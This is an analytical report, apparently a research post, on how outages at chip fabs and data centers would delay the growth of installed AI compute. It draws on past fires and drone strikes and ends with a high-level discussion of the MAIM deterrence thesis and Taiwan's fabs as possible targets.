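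If TSMC lost a 3nm fab, it could replace some of the output without waiting for a new building. It is already converting 5nm machines in Taiwan to make 3nm chips, and it shifts production between its 7nm, 5nm and 3nm lines. It could convert more machines, but that would leave less capacity for customers who use the older processes.

### How much comes from one place

TSMC makes the vast majority of leading-edge processors. NOWnews reports that its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in October 2026 that all AI customers work with the company. This is his own account, and Chinese chipmakers supply some AI processors to developers in China, but the claim is close to true elsewhere. Samsung and Intel also run leading-edge fabs, but switching to them typically takes a year or more.

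The Semiconductor Industry Association and Boston Consulting Group estimated in 2024 that Taiwan had 69% of the world's 2022 capacity for making logic chips (chips that process data rather than store it) below 10nm, and South Korea had the other 31%. Taiwan's share for AI processors was surely higher, since TSMC made nearly all of them and had no leading-edge plant outside Taiwan until 2024. The two groups forecast that by 2032 Taiwan's share of capacity for all logic chips below 10nm would fall to 47% and the United States' share would rise from zero to 28%.

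By late 2026 the new plants had made only a small difference. TSMC's only leading-edge fab in volume production outside Taiwan was its first Arizona fab, which uses a 4nm process. AI processors moved from 4nm to 3nm between late 2025 and 2026, so the fab was increasing its output just as the newest processors were moving off its process. TSMC will not begin 3nm production abroad until 2027, and until then Taiwan will make all of the company's 3nm and 2nm chips.

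About 70% of TSMC's new fabs will also be in Taiwan, going by United Daily News, which counts 13 to come there over the next several years and five or six abroad. This count may understate the American share, because TSMC said in 2024 that each Arizona fab would have about twice the clean-room area of a typical one. In July 2026 the company added $100 billion to its investment in Arizona for at least four more plants, but it set no fixed schedule.

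Advanced packaging is at least as hard to find elsewhere, since virtually all high-end AI chips use TSMC's CoWoS packaging. At the start of 2026, TSMC was still applying for permits to build another packaging plant in Arizona, so processors made there probably still depend on Taiwan for packaging, and the American wafers would be of little use if Taiwan's packaging plants stopped.

Three companies make nearly all high-bandwidth memory: SK Hynix and Samsung, mostly in South Korea, and Micron, mostly in Taiwan and Japan. Most of the world's supply would survive a disaster in Taiwan but not one in South Korea. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes EUV machines, so an earthquake in Taiwan could destroy machines that chipmakers already own but not the factory that makes new ones.

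### Does concentration make an outage long?

Writers who worry about chip supply often go straight from these facts to a forecast of an outage lasting years. The argument has three steps:

1. Nearly all advanced AI processors depend on plants in one region.
2. If those plants stop, nobody else can replace their output quickly.
3. So the world will go without new AI processors until somebody builds new plants, which takes years.

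The first two steps are well supported. The third depends on the rarely stated premise that the plants would be beyond repair and that nobody could come to help. If most of the machines can be repaired, the right comparison is with Naka in 2011, where wafer capacity took about five months to return, or TSMC in 2024, where it took three days.

As an invented example, suppose a region has ten identical fabs. A disaster destroys two of them, stops three for six months and stops the other five for a week. In the first year, the region loses 2 + 1.5 + 0.1 = 3.6 plant-years of capacity, or 36% of its normal output, before counting ruined wafers. After six months, output is back to 80% of normal, and it stays there until the replacements open two or three years later.

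If the region makes 90% of the world's supply, the disaster removes about 32% of a year's world output. If it makes 45%, the same disaster removes about 16%. The plants recover on the same dates in both cases, because recovery time depends on the damage, not on the region's share of supply.

Concentration does lengthen an outage in some ways. It leaves less spare capacity elsewhere, so the world takes longer to make up the lost chips. It can also mean that the same disaster hits the people needed for repairs. TSMC warns in its annual report that most of its plants, and those of many of its suppliers and service providers, are in areas prone to natural disasters. Most of the engineers who know its machines best live in Taiwan, and after a severe earthquake they would have families and homes to look after. In 2011 Renesas could draw on help from the rest of Japan, but TSMC would need more of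 its help from overseas, where fewer people know its processes.

A single company with many fabs has advantages too. TSMC can move parts, engineers and wafers between plants that run the same process, and it can decide which fab to repair first. Renesas, by contrast, had to negotiate with outside manufacturers for extra output in 2021. TSMC would probably also get priority from equipment makers, because its customers include most of the world's largest technology companies. How much these advantages help depends on whether enough of its plants survive.

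The premise of total loss is still the weakest part of the argument, at least for natural disasters and accidents. None of the cases here left a fab beyond repair, not even the magnitude 9 earthquake that cut the power and stopped several plants at once. The record can't rule out something worse, because it contains few severe events and no deliberate destruction, and anyone who models an attack has to justify assuming total loss separately. Five to seven months is a reasonable estimate of the recovery time for a single badly damaged plant, while three to four years is reasonable only for plants that have to be rebuilt.

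## Chips already installed against chips not yet made

If a disaster destroyed two of a region's ten fabs and stopped three more for half a year, the AI chips in data centers elsewhere would keep running. Those chips are the world's installed compute, which grows as new chips arrive each month. A fab outage slows that growth, while damage to a data center reduces the compute already installed.

The harm from a lost month of production therefore depends on how much a month's new chips add to those already running. For AI chips, that addition is unusually large because the installed stock has been doubling in less than a year.

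### How fast installed compute grows

AI chips differ in speed, so Epoch AI counts them in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would have the same peak computing speed. The H100 was the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the total sold by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100 equivalents.

In January 2026 Epoch AI fitted a trend to quarterly sales since 2022 and found growth of 3.3 times a year. The latest estimates on its *AI chips* page are lower.

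| Published | What grew | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | capacity sold each quarter, since 2022 | 3.3 times | 7 months |
| May 2026 | total stock, during 2025 | about 3 times | 7.6 months |
| October 2026 | capacity sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5 times | 9 months |
| November 2026 | computing capacity, over one year | 2.6 times | 8.7 months |

The conversion to months is:

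doubling time = 12 months ÷ log2(growth per year)

Here log2 counts doublings. Growth of 2.6 times is 1.38 doublings, and 12 ÷ 1.38 = 8.7 months.

The January and October figures describe the flow, but the model below uses the growth of the stock. With steady growth, the two double in the same time. When the flow's growth slows, the stock's growth slows later, which fits the figures in the table. Nine months is therefore a reasonable estimate of the stock's doubling time, D.

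Epoch AI found some evidence of a further slowdown since 2024, but it was not statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Nvidia starts selling its next generation of chips, called Rubin.

At D = 9 months the stock grows by 8% a month, and half of all installed compute is less than nine months old.

### Losing part of the stock

Suppose the stock of installed chips is 100 today and would normally reach 200 in nine months and 400 in 18. Now suppose half of today's stock disappears overnight, but chipmakers still deliver as many chips as they otherwise would have.

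The stock falls to 50, its level nine months ago, so the delay is nine months. Over the next nine months chipmakers add 100, the same as they would have without the loss, and the stock reaches 150 instead of 200. Without the loss, it would have reached 150 after 5.3 months, so the delay is now 3.7 months. After 18 months the stock is 350 instead of 400, a delay of 1.7 months.

In general, if a share f of the stock is lost, the delay n doublings later is:

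delay = −log2(1 − f × 2^−n) × D

The term f × 2^−n is the lost compute as a share of what the stock would have been by then without the loss. It halves each time that stock doubles, because the amount lost stays the same, so the delay would shrink even if nobody replaced the lost chips.

### Losing part of the flow

Suppose all the world's AI chip production stops for 4.5 months, half a doubling time, but the chips already running are unaffected. The stock stays at 100 instead of rising to 141. When production resumes, the delay is 4.5 months, the same as the length of the halt.

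The delay after the restart depends on how much chipmakers produce when they resume. If they go straight to the output they would have reached without the halt, the stock stays 41 short permanently, but that shortfall becomes a smaller share of the total as the stock grows. Nine months after the restart, the stock is 241 instead of 283, a delay of 2.1 months. If they resume at the output they had when they stopped and grow from there at the old rate, the stock stays 4.5 months behind where it would have been.

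| Event | Delay at once, or when the halt ends | One doubling (9 months) later | Two doublings (18 months) later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the stock lost | 1 D = 9 months | 0.42 D = 3.7 months | 0.19 D = 1.7 months |
| 90% of the stock lost | 3.3 D = 30 months | 0.86 D = 7.8 months | 0.37 D = 3.3 months |
| All production halted for D/2, then back on its old path | 0.5 D = 4.5 months | 0.23 D = 2.1 months | 0.11 D = 1.0 month |
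| The same halt, with growth of production also set back by D/2 | 0.5 D = 4.5 months | 0.5 D = 4.5 months | 0.5 D = 4.5 months |

A halt of length T has the same effect, at the moment it ends, as losing this share of the stock:

f = 1 − 2^(−T ÷ D)

A one-month halt of all production is equivalent to losing 7% of installed compute, a three-month halt to 21%, and a nine-month halt to half. If production stopped everywhere for three years, roughly the time it might take to replace a fab in Taiwan, the equivalent loss would be 94%.

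So in the first weeks, losing a large part of the stock is much worse than an outage of any length seen so far. Over a year or two, an outage can become the worse of the two if it also sets back the growth of production, because that effect doesn't fade (last row of the table).

An accident at one fab probably reduces future production capacity only slightly. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues that a few cautious companies effectively capped today's output of AI chips through their investment decisions over the past few years. New fabs take years to build, so a fire this year does not change the number due to open next year, unless repairs divert machines and engineers from those new fabs.

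Part of the growth in computing power comes from better designs, and design work would continue during an outage. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped 65% more TPUs, the AI chips it supplies to Google, in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, with twice the total computing power.

If a disaster wrecked several fabs, equipment makers would have to replace the machines in those fabs as well as supply the new ones, and the delay would be closer to the one in the last row of the table.

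### Why an outage takes months to reach the data center

These delays all start after the day of the outage, because a finished wafer spends about ten weeks in testing, packaging and assembly, and then someone has to install the module and switch it on.

The installation time is uncertain. In May 2025, CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, put it at about three months, and by the end of that year it said "within weeks". Chip companies may also book a sale before the data center's owner has received the chips. Epoch AI estimates that of the 20 million H100 equivalents sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million were running if the lag from sale to operation is one quarter, and about 12 million if it is two quarters.

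| Time from sale to operation | Time from finished wafer to running chip |
|---|---|
| about 4 weeks | about 3 months |
| one quarter | about 5 months |
| two quarters | about 8 months |

If chips take five months to get from the fab to installation, then after a 4.5-month halt began at the processor fabs, installed compute would keep growing as usual for five months. It would then stop growing for 4.5 months. A developer whose training run started within those five months would not be affected.

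Damage to a data center takes effect immediately. An outage at a packaging plant would affect data centers sooner than an outage at a fab, because fewer production stages follow packaging.

The packaging stage may have a little more slack, because finished wafers sometimes wait there. According to Epoch AI, some of Nvidia's processors had left the fab but had not yet been packaged in the third quarter of 2025. If packaging is the slowest stage, a short stoppage at the fab only uses up this queue.

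### Fifty lost days at a tenth of the supply

No accident described so far stopped the whole industry. A more realistic case is a plant that makes 10% of the world's AI chips and loses the equivalent of 50 days of full production, about as many as the Naka plant lost after its fire.

The world loses 10% of its output for 50 days, which is equivalent to five full days of output. If the stock of chips doubles every nine months (D = 9 months), it grows by about a quarter of one percent a day, so it ends up about 1.3% smaller than it would have been. For the 16 million H100 equivalents running at the end of 2025, that would be a shortfall of roughly 200,000.

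- When the loss reaches data centers, the delay is five days.
- Nine months later it is two and a half days, if production is back on its old path.
- If the growth of production was also set back, the delay stays at five days.

Counting the ruined wafers, as in the 70 days of output that Naka's customers lost, raises the figure from five days to seven. Spare capacity elsewhere would reduce it, though little was available in 2026. According to CNAS, utilisation of TSMC's 3nm lines rose from about 70% in early 2025 to around 100% or above by late 2025, partly because the company postponed maintenance.

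The five-day loss is an average across all users. A project that bought all its new chips from the damaged plant would lose 50 days unless it found chips elsewhere.

The regional disaster in the previous section gives a rough upper end for accidents. If that region makes 90% of the world's supply, production falls 45% below normal for six months and then stays 18% below until replacement fabs open. Once the pipeline has emptied, six months of the 45% loss leave the stock about two and a half months behind where it would have been. The delay then stays near that level, because if production stays 18% below normal for long enough, the stock also ends up 18% too small. This assumes that the missing share stays at 18%, which is probably pessimistic, since the two destroyed fabs would be a shrinking part of a growing industry.

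An outage's effect on AI also depends on whether the plant's output goes mostly to AI. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, by value, but only about 12% of its advanced logic production. Most of the other logic chips went into products such as phones. If a plant making 10% of advanced logic wafers had stopped that year, AI companies could have outbid phone makers for the remaining wafers and might have lost almost no supply. They would have had few other buyers to outbid for memory or packaging.

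This option is more limited now. CNAS argues that AI chips are reaching the limits of TSMC's total capacity on some lines, especially 3nm, and describes packaging as less of a constraint than in 2023.

### When power is the limit

The model assumes every chip starts working as soon as it is installed. But according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, chips sit in warehouses if the grid cannot supply enough power.

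If power limits the growth of installed compute, a fab outage does less harm, because data center owners can draw on idle chips while production is down. A reserve equal to 5% of the running stock would cover a halt of all production for about 19 days, and one equal to 25% would cover nearly three months. Sales figures don't show how large the reserve is, because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts chips that are ready to install, whether or not they are online.

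The reserve was probably small in 2026. CNAS reports that power was the most common constraint in 2024 and 2025, but that chip production had become the tighter one by May 2026. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that the bottleneck "goes back and forth" and was chips again. C.C. Wei of TSMC also said that the limit was wafers, not power. Both men have reasons to talk up demand for chips, but 3nm lines were nearly full, which supports their claims. The main constraint also varied by company, and in late 2025 Microsoft still named energy as its main concern.

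The two constraints also affect each other. A company that expects to run short of power orders fewer chips, so a large stock of idle chips is unlikely to last long.

Even when electricity limits computing, a chip factory outage would do some harm by delaying the replacement of old chips with more efficient ones. Epoch AI estimates that leading chips become about 40% more energy-efficient each year. At that rate, replacing three-year-old chips with new ones would give an owner about 2.7 times as much computing from the same electricity.

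### The world's delay and one project's delay

The formulas describe the world's chip stock, but MAIM and similar theses are about single projects. A project can avoid much of the delay by taking chips from other users.

Epoch AI tentatively estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the AI compute in operation, and that the five developers with the most compute together probably used less than half. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their compute from cloud companies, so they could try to replace lost chips by renting ones that other customers had been using. If the world lost half its stock evenly, a developer with 12% would need 24% of what remained to keep the same amount of compute. That would be expensive, and contracts with other customers would slow it down, but it might be possible.

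A large transfer of installed computing capacity has already happened without any accident. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent from its rival xAI an entire data center with about 300,000 H100 equivalents, plus part of a second one, for up to $15 billion a year.

Reallocating compute helps with both kinds of loss, but it shifts the delay to whoever can't pay. Reallocation will also get harder. In an illustration by Epoch AI, two leading developers start with 20% of the world's compute and grow a third faster than the total. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. A developer with that much compute would have few other users to outbid, so a loss of production would disrupt almost only its own plans.

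A single project can also lose a larger share of its compute than the world does. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covers 86 sites that hold an estimated 44% of global AI compute, or about half a percent each on average. Losing one average site would set the world's stock back by two days. But by Epoch AI's estimates, some developers had around half of their compute or more on one or two campuses at the end of 2025, so their f could be 50% or higher when the world's f is half a percent.

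OpenAI's compute also doubles faster than the world's. It grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, which means a doubling time, D, of six months. Losing half of its chips would therefore set OpenAI back six months, compared with nine months for the world, provided its new deliveries continued on schedule. A faster-growing project recovers sooner from a loss of installed chips but suffers more from a loss of supply, because a larger share of its compute next year will come from chips not yet made.

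### Worn-out chips and better algorithms

The model also assumes that chips last forever. Epoch AI estimates that they typically last three to six years, but considers the effect of wear on the total negligible while the stock is growing this fast. That holds for short outages. If every chip wore out after exactly four years, about 1% of the stock would be lost during a 4.5-month halt, on top of the missing growth.

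This doesn't hold for long halts. In a three-year halt, about 38% of the running chips would reach the end of their life with nothing to replace them. Owners would presumably keep old chips running as long as they could, so the real figure might be lower. But chips also stop being used for the most demanding work before they break. Epoch AI found that the median time from a leading chip's release to the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years.

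Better algorithms work in the opposite direction, since they let a developer do more with the chips it has. If they doubled the useful output of every chip every nine months (an invented figure), useful compute would double twice in that time, and all the delays in the earlier table would halve. Losing half the stock would set a developer back 4.5 months instead of nine, and a 4.5-month halt would set it back a little over two. The comparison between stock and flow doesn't change, but both matter less. Research on algorithms also uses compute, though, so an outage might slow that progress.

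The comparison also depends heavily on how compute is measured. H100 equivalents measure arithmetic speed, but the work of AI agents also depends on memory and on the links between chips. Epoch AI built an index that reflects this. On that index, the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, doubling about every five and a half months, while arithmetic capacity alone grew 2.6-fold. With this faster growth, a given loss of installed chips sets the world back by only about three-fifths as many months, but a production halt still leaves the world behind by the full length of the halt on the day it ends. New chips are therefore more valuable relative to old ones than the model assumes, which also makes the fabs that produce them more valuable.

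## How long data centers take to recover

The previous section calculated how far a loss of installed chips sets computing back if new deliveries continue as planned. It left out the time needed to repair the data center, which depends on whether the owner has lost the service, the building or the chips. A power cut may stop the service and leave everything else intact, while a fire can ruin a building whose servers still work after cleaning.

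The three dates that mark the end of a fab outage also apply to data centers, with recovery measured by the number of running servers. Recovered service, the day customers can do as much computing as before, replaces recovered shipments. This date does not have to come last, because customers who keep copies of their data elsewhere can switch to other machines before anyone re-enters the damaged building.

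A data center also has no cycle time, since a server does useful work as soon as someone switches it on. Its closest equivalent to a chip factory's work in progress is data stored in only one place.

### Strasbourg, March 2021

A fire broke out at 00:47 on 10 March 2021 at the Strasbourg site of the French cloud company OVHcloud, which had four data centers there, SBG1 to SBG4. The official French investigation placed the start of the fire in a power room but gave no definitive cause, according to Data Center Dynamics' *OVHcloud SBG2 fire report reveals water was detected near power inverters*. Computer Weekly's *OVHcloud datacentre fire* (2021) reports that the fire destroyed SBG2 and four of the 12 server rooms in SBG1. The other two buildings were undamaged, but firefighters needed the power off across the whole site, so all four data centers went offline.

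OVHcloud's log, *Información actualizada sobre la situación en Estrasburgo* (2021), dates the restart to 17 March, day 7. Two days later smoke appeared in a battery room, and the company cut the power to SBG1 and SBG4 again until 22 March. OVHcloud's *Fire at our Strasbourg Site* (2021) lists SBG3 and SBG4 as operational on 2 April, day 23. Data Center Dynamics reported that OVHcloud's founder, Octave Klaba, had forecast that all servers would be running around 21 March in SBG4 and by about 25 March in SBG3. Both buildings were undamaged, but SBG4 was up to 12 days late and SBG3 up to 8. Cleaning off soot took up much of the time, with more than 80 specialists working through SBG3 at 600 to 700 servers a day.

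According to Techzine's *OVHcloud’s SBG1 datacenter is a write-off after all*, OVHcloud wrote off the SBG1 building after the second smoke alarm but moved the intact servers to other buildings. By 23 April, only 150 of them were not yet connected.

OVHcloud lost the SBG2 building and the 14,046 servers in it. The company makes its own servers, had 2,000 in stock, and raised its factory's output from 1,500 a week to more than 3,000. At the old rate, building 14,046 servers would have taken over nine weeks. By 23 April, a little over six weeks after the fire, OVHcloud had delivered 14,472 replacements in its other data centers and counted 113,000 of the 120,000 affected services as fully recovered. It had only just decided to rebuild SBG1, SBG2 and SBG4, which it expected to take many months.

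Customers whose service was "recovered" often got an equivalent service on another machine. Those whose only copy of their data had burned did not get it back, and Data Center Dynamics lists the video game *Rust* among the services that lost some data.

### Daejeon, September 2025

On the evening of 26 September 2025, a battery caught fire while workers were moving it out of a server room at the South Korean government's main data center in Daejeon. The fire burned out one server room on the fifth floor, but staff had to shut down all 709 government systems in the building. The official account is *AI정부 인프라 거버넌스･혁신 추진방향* (2026), a report by the country's national AI strategy committee (국가인공지능전략위원회).

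Technicians began restoring systems at 20:00 on 28 September, two days after the fire, once the air conditioning and the network on the lower floors worked again. The rest took much longer:

- By noon on 29 September, 62 systems were running, out of 647 in the government's first count, according to Asia Business Daily's *96 Systems Completely Destroyed, Four Weeks Expected for Relocation and Setup*.
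- By 31 October, day 35, all 40 top-priority systems and 89% of the total were back, as Asia Business Daily reported.
- On 14 November, day 49, the last of 693 systems that the government restored on site came back.
- On 30 December, day 95, it finished the remaining 16, which it had moved to a center in Daegu.

The formula for lost production days also works here if the share of systems running replaces the share of capacity. Assuming that share changed steadily between these dates, the 95-day outage amounts to about 20 lost days. This estimate is rough because the number of running systems is unknown for most of October and the post office's system counts the same as a minor website.

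The government first expected to rebuild the 96 destroyed systems in Daegu within four weeks, but it moved only 16 of them there, and the last came back about two months late. An official of the data center told the committee that many systems had no standby copy, so staff had to restore backups by hand and buy new equipment. Of the first 152 billion won in emergency money, 130 billion went to computing equipment and only 16 billion to the building. Officials' working files were lost permanently. Asia Business Daily's *'NIRS Fire' Fully Restored After 95 Days* reports that the storage service that held them had no backup.

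### The Gulf, from March 2026

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, divides each of its regions into availability zones, groups of data centers far enough apart for one to survive an accident in another. At the start of March 2026, Iranian drones hit two AWS sites in the United Arab Emirates directly, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. *Amazon Web Services' data centres in UAE, Bahrain damaged by drone strikes* (Goel, 2026) reports the company's first account, which said that two of the three Emirati zones were not operating normally and described structural damage, power failures and water damage from firefighting.

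AWS's forecasts of its recovery time lengthened quickly. Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), a copy of the company's status messages, shows that on the morning of 2 March AWS expected the Bahrain recovery to take "many hours", and by that afternoon at least a day. Shortly after midnight, it expected a "prolonged" recovery in both countries. On 30 April it expected to need several months, according to Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months* (2026). Further strikes damaged the Bahrain region in late March and April, so bad forecasting doesn't explain all of the increase.

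*AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that AWS said on 15 September it could not restore data held only in one of the Emirati zones. Nor could it restore data held only in Bahrain. InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) adds that the Bahrain damage spanned several zones and exceeded what AWS had designed its services to withstand. AWS promised an update on the Emirates in the coming months and, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026), one on Bahrain in early 2027. Nearly eight months after the first strikes, neither country had a date for full service.

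Customers that had prepared recovered much sooner. AWS said in September that most customers had resumed operations in other regions, using backups or data they could still reach. Centrum.cz's *Íránské drony vyřadily datová centra Amazonu* reports that Careem, a ride-hailing and delivery company, moved its systems overnight and announced full service the next day. But MongoDB's *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026), a status page from a database company that rents AWS machines, reported in September that workloads in Bahrain could not run there or be moved elsewhere.

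That page and Pingoru's both mark the incident as resolved, Pingoru's after 50 days. MongoDB says it marked the incident resolved to tidy its status page and that the problem was still going on, so status pages would give a badly wrong length for this outage.

Few computers may have been destroyed. According to Centrum.cz, an internal AWS document obtained by Business Insider lists 14 server racks out of operation and five more hit at the worst-damaged Emirati site. Large data centers hold hundreds of racks or more. If these second-hand figures are right, most of the delay comes from damage to the building and its power and cooling systems, and from a war that kept interrupting repairs.

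| | Strasbourg, 2021 | Daejeon, 2025 | AWS in the Gulf, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart | day 7 | day 2 | no date for Bahrain or for one Emirati zone |
| Full capacity | day 23 at the latest in the two undamaged buildings | day 95, partly at another site | no date |
| Recovered service | 94% by day 44 | 89% by day 35, all by day 95 | most customers running elsewhere by September |
| Loss of AI training hardware | none reported | none reported | none reported |

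The last row shows a serious limit on what we can learn from these cases about AI projects. As far as their operators have described them, none of the three sites was a campus for training large models. OVHcloud rented out ordinary servers, and the Daejeon systems did administrative work. AWS's notices name general computing, storage and databases. Its general computing service also rents out AI chips, so some of those may have been among the losses.

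### Rebuilding a large AI site

Construction times for AI sites vary widely. xAI says it built its first data center in Memphis in 122 days in 2024, but it started with an empty factory building. Epoch AI's estimates for sites of about a gigawatt ranged from roughly one to three and a half years, counted from the start of construction.

Replacing electrical equipment can take longer than rebuilding the data center itself. Wood Mackenzie's *Mind the gap* gives average waits in the second quarter of 2025 of 128 weeks, or about two and a half years, for power transformers and 44 weeks for switchgear, the switches and breakers that distribute power and cut it off. pv magazine (2026) cites PwC analysts who put the wait for high-capacity transformers at up to four years. Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* gives shorter waits of over 12 months for most units and over 24 for the largest.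 The estimates probably differ because they cover different regions and sizes. Power Magazine notes that the smaller transformers used in local distribution have become easier to get, while ColoradoBiz reports that data center construction is pushing switchgear and circuit breakers towards a larger shortage.

Wood Mackenzie's averages don't cover cooling equipment. At Daejeon, technicians had repaired the air conditioning on three floors about a day and a half after the fire started. The wait for new cooling equipment at a large site may be similar to the wait for switchgear, but this is only a guess.

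An owner can order all of these at once, so recovery time depends on the longest wait. If a fire destroyed a large site but spared its grid connection and transformers, rebuilding would take perhaps one to three years, mostly for construction. If the fire also destroyed the transformers, waiting for replacements alone would take two and a half years on average.

These waits apply to an ordinary buyer in the queue. OVHcloud sent two containers of network and high-voltage equipment to Strasbourg two days after the fire, and an owner with spares, or with a supplier willing to serve it first, could do something similar on a larger scale. But a large AI site uses far more power than OVHcloud's buildings did, so temporary equipment would probably supply only part of what it needs. Repairs also compete with new projects. EnterpriseAM reports that construction has continued on more than $100 billion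 of AI projects in the Gulf, with some delays because so many data centers are being built worldwide.

### Replacement chips come from the same fabs

OVHcloud could double its server production because it was assembling parts that other companies had already made. The owner of an AI site can't do this with AI chips. A new order takes five to seven months, plus installation, and when the market is sold out, nearly all existing modules belong to other buyers.

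If production adds about a quarter of one percent to installed compute each day, as in the previous section, a site with 1% of the world's AI chips holds about four days of world output. Under the catch-up rule, an industry with 5% spare capacity would need 80 days to make up that output, and one with 1% would need 400. With no spare capacity, all the replacements would come out of other customers' orders. An owner that normally receives a tenth of the world's new chips could instead use its own deliveries, but would need 40 days' worth to replace the lost site.

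A fab outage at the same time would delay recovery further. If the plant that makes the replacement chips stopped for 50 days, the owner of the destroyed data center would wait up to 50 days longer, though chips already in packaging would shorten the delay. A fab can keep making chips whatever happens to the data centers that use them.

The shortage of chips also changes which loss is worse. When chips are scarce, other data centers are likely to have spare space and power, so an owner who loses the building but saves the chips can install them there, much as OVHcloud did with the servers from SBG1. When power is scarce, the building and its grid connection are harder to replace. By May 2026 chips were a tighter limit than power, so losing them would probably delay an owner longer than losing only the building, provided the owner could find space for the chips elsewhere.

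### Moving a training run

Developers training a large model regularly save copies of it, called checkpoints. If a site fails, they can resume from the last checkpoint at another site, losing only the work done since then, perhaps a few hours. Fabs can't do this, because nobody can copy a half-finished wafer.

The second site needs enough chips of a suitable type, with fast links between them. Even a developer that owns or rents such a site has to displace other work there, such as experiments or the models that serve its customers. A developer with half its compute on one campus may have no second site large enough, and its run would continue more slowly or wait for rented capacity. Moving to another kind of chip would also require adapting software. A fair estimate is hours to days for a developer with a suitable cluster ready, and weeks or more for one without, but none of the three outages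 tested this.

The copy also has to exist elsewhere before the accident, just as a second chip plant has to qualify before the first one stops. For 2026, the Korean government budgeted 212 billion won to run 13 ordinary systems in two places at once, and 94 billion won to keep replicated data for 121 more. That is about 16 billion won per system for the first method and under 1 billion for the second, though the 13 are presumably larger. Storing checkpoints at a second site is like the second method, and it costs little compared with the training run. The expensive part is having a second cluster to load them on.

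### Chip plants and data centers compared

"Observed" in the table means that an owner, an official body or the press reported it in one of the outages described so far. "Estimated" covers calculations, forecasts and judgments.

| | Chip plant | Data center |
|---|---|---|
| Time to restart | hours to 87 days (observed: TSMC in 2024, Renesas in 2011) | 2 to 7 days after a fire; no date after nearly eight months in Bahrain (observed) |
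| Time to replace | about 3 to 4 years in Taiwan (estimated) | 1 to 3.5 years for a large site, longer if it needs new transformers; at least 5 to 7 months for newly made AI chips (estimated) |
| When the effect is felt | 3 to 8 months after the processor fab stops, in AI data centers (estimated) | at once (observed) |
| Whether work can move | to a plant that starts qualifying after the accident, about 18 weeks; to another manufacturer, typically a year or more (estimated) | ordinary services with copies elsewhere, overnight to several weeks (observed); a training run, hours to days if a large enough cluster is ready (estimated) |
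| Who else is harmed | customers in other industries, such as carmakers in 2021 (observed); for an AI processor fab, every developer that buys from it (estimated) | everyone who uses the site, such as the owners of 120,000 services in Strasbourg (observed); for a site that one developer uses alone, mainly that developer and buyers it outbids for chips (estimated) |

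## Whether interrupting chip supply would delay a rival's AI project

Lost chip production takes a long time to replace, and a fast-growing AI project will need far more chips next year than it has now. Writers on security policy have therefore asked whether a state that feared a rival's project would try to cut off its chips. Recovery times alone aren't enough to answer this, because the rival would react to the loss, other countries buy from the same plants, and a state that feared discovery might not act at all.

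### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) in 2025. They modelled the name on mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither side will launch nuclear weapons if both would perish. A state that first built superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, might dominate all the others, so they expect its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the leading AI powers are already in this position because AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage. The measures they describe range from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centers, and they include chip plants among the possible targets of covert sabotage.

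AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* notes that MAIM relies mainly on preventive sabotage, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation. Retaliation only has to be terrible enough to deter the other side, but preventive sabotage also has to work, because a rival that lost only a few weeks could carry on. So the length of a chip outage matters to MAIM in a way that the exact damage from a nuclear strike doesn't matter to nuclear deterrence.

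Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review of the debate, restates the thesis as three claims. He takes the United States as the leader and China as the worried rival, and gives each claim a probability that assumes the earlier ones hold:

1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70%).
2. China then takes action that delays American AI development by at least six months (about 60%).
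3. The United States backs down rather than risk a world war (about 60%).

These multiply to about 25%. The figures are one researcher's judgment, but the six months in the second claim is a useful threshold for assessing a chip outage.

His 25% estimate covers every kind of sabotage. He lists six, from cyberattacks to nuclear detonations, and none is specific to chip plants. The probability that a state would slow its rival by sabotaging chip plants must be lower.

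Delaney also separates the prediction that MAIM will happen from the recommendation that governments should want it. Someone might think sabotage is likely but deplore it, or think that a shared fear of sabotage would make the world safer but doubt that this fear will arise.

### Taiwan's plants as a target

The case for chip plants in particular comes mostly from writing about Taiwan. Analysts have long thought that the island's chip industry protected it, since a war would also cut China off from chips it needed, an idea they call the silicon shield. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025), in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, argue that American export controls are weakening this shield.

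They argue that the United States holds a narrow lead in AI that depends on chips made in Taiwan. Export controls keep the best of those chips from China, so China has less to lose than before if the plants stop, while the United States has as much to lose as ever. If Beijing came to believe that the United States was about to gain an insurmountable advantage, it would have a new reason to move against Taiwan, in addition to its old political ones.

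Powers-Riggs and Bresnick add that the opportunity may be shrinking. TSMC is building plants abroad, and once those can meet more of the American demand, a stoppage in Taiwan will do the United States less harm. They didn't expect any meaningful independence from Taiwan before 2030. That forecast still looks reasonable, because in late 2026 TSMC still made all its 3nm and 2nm chips on the island.

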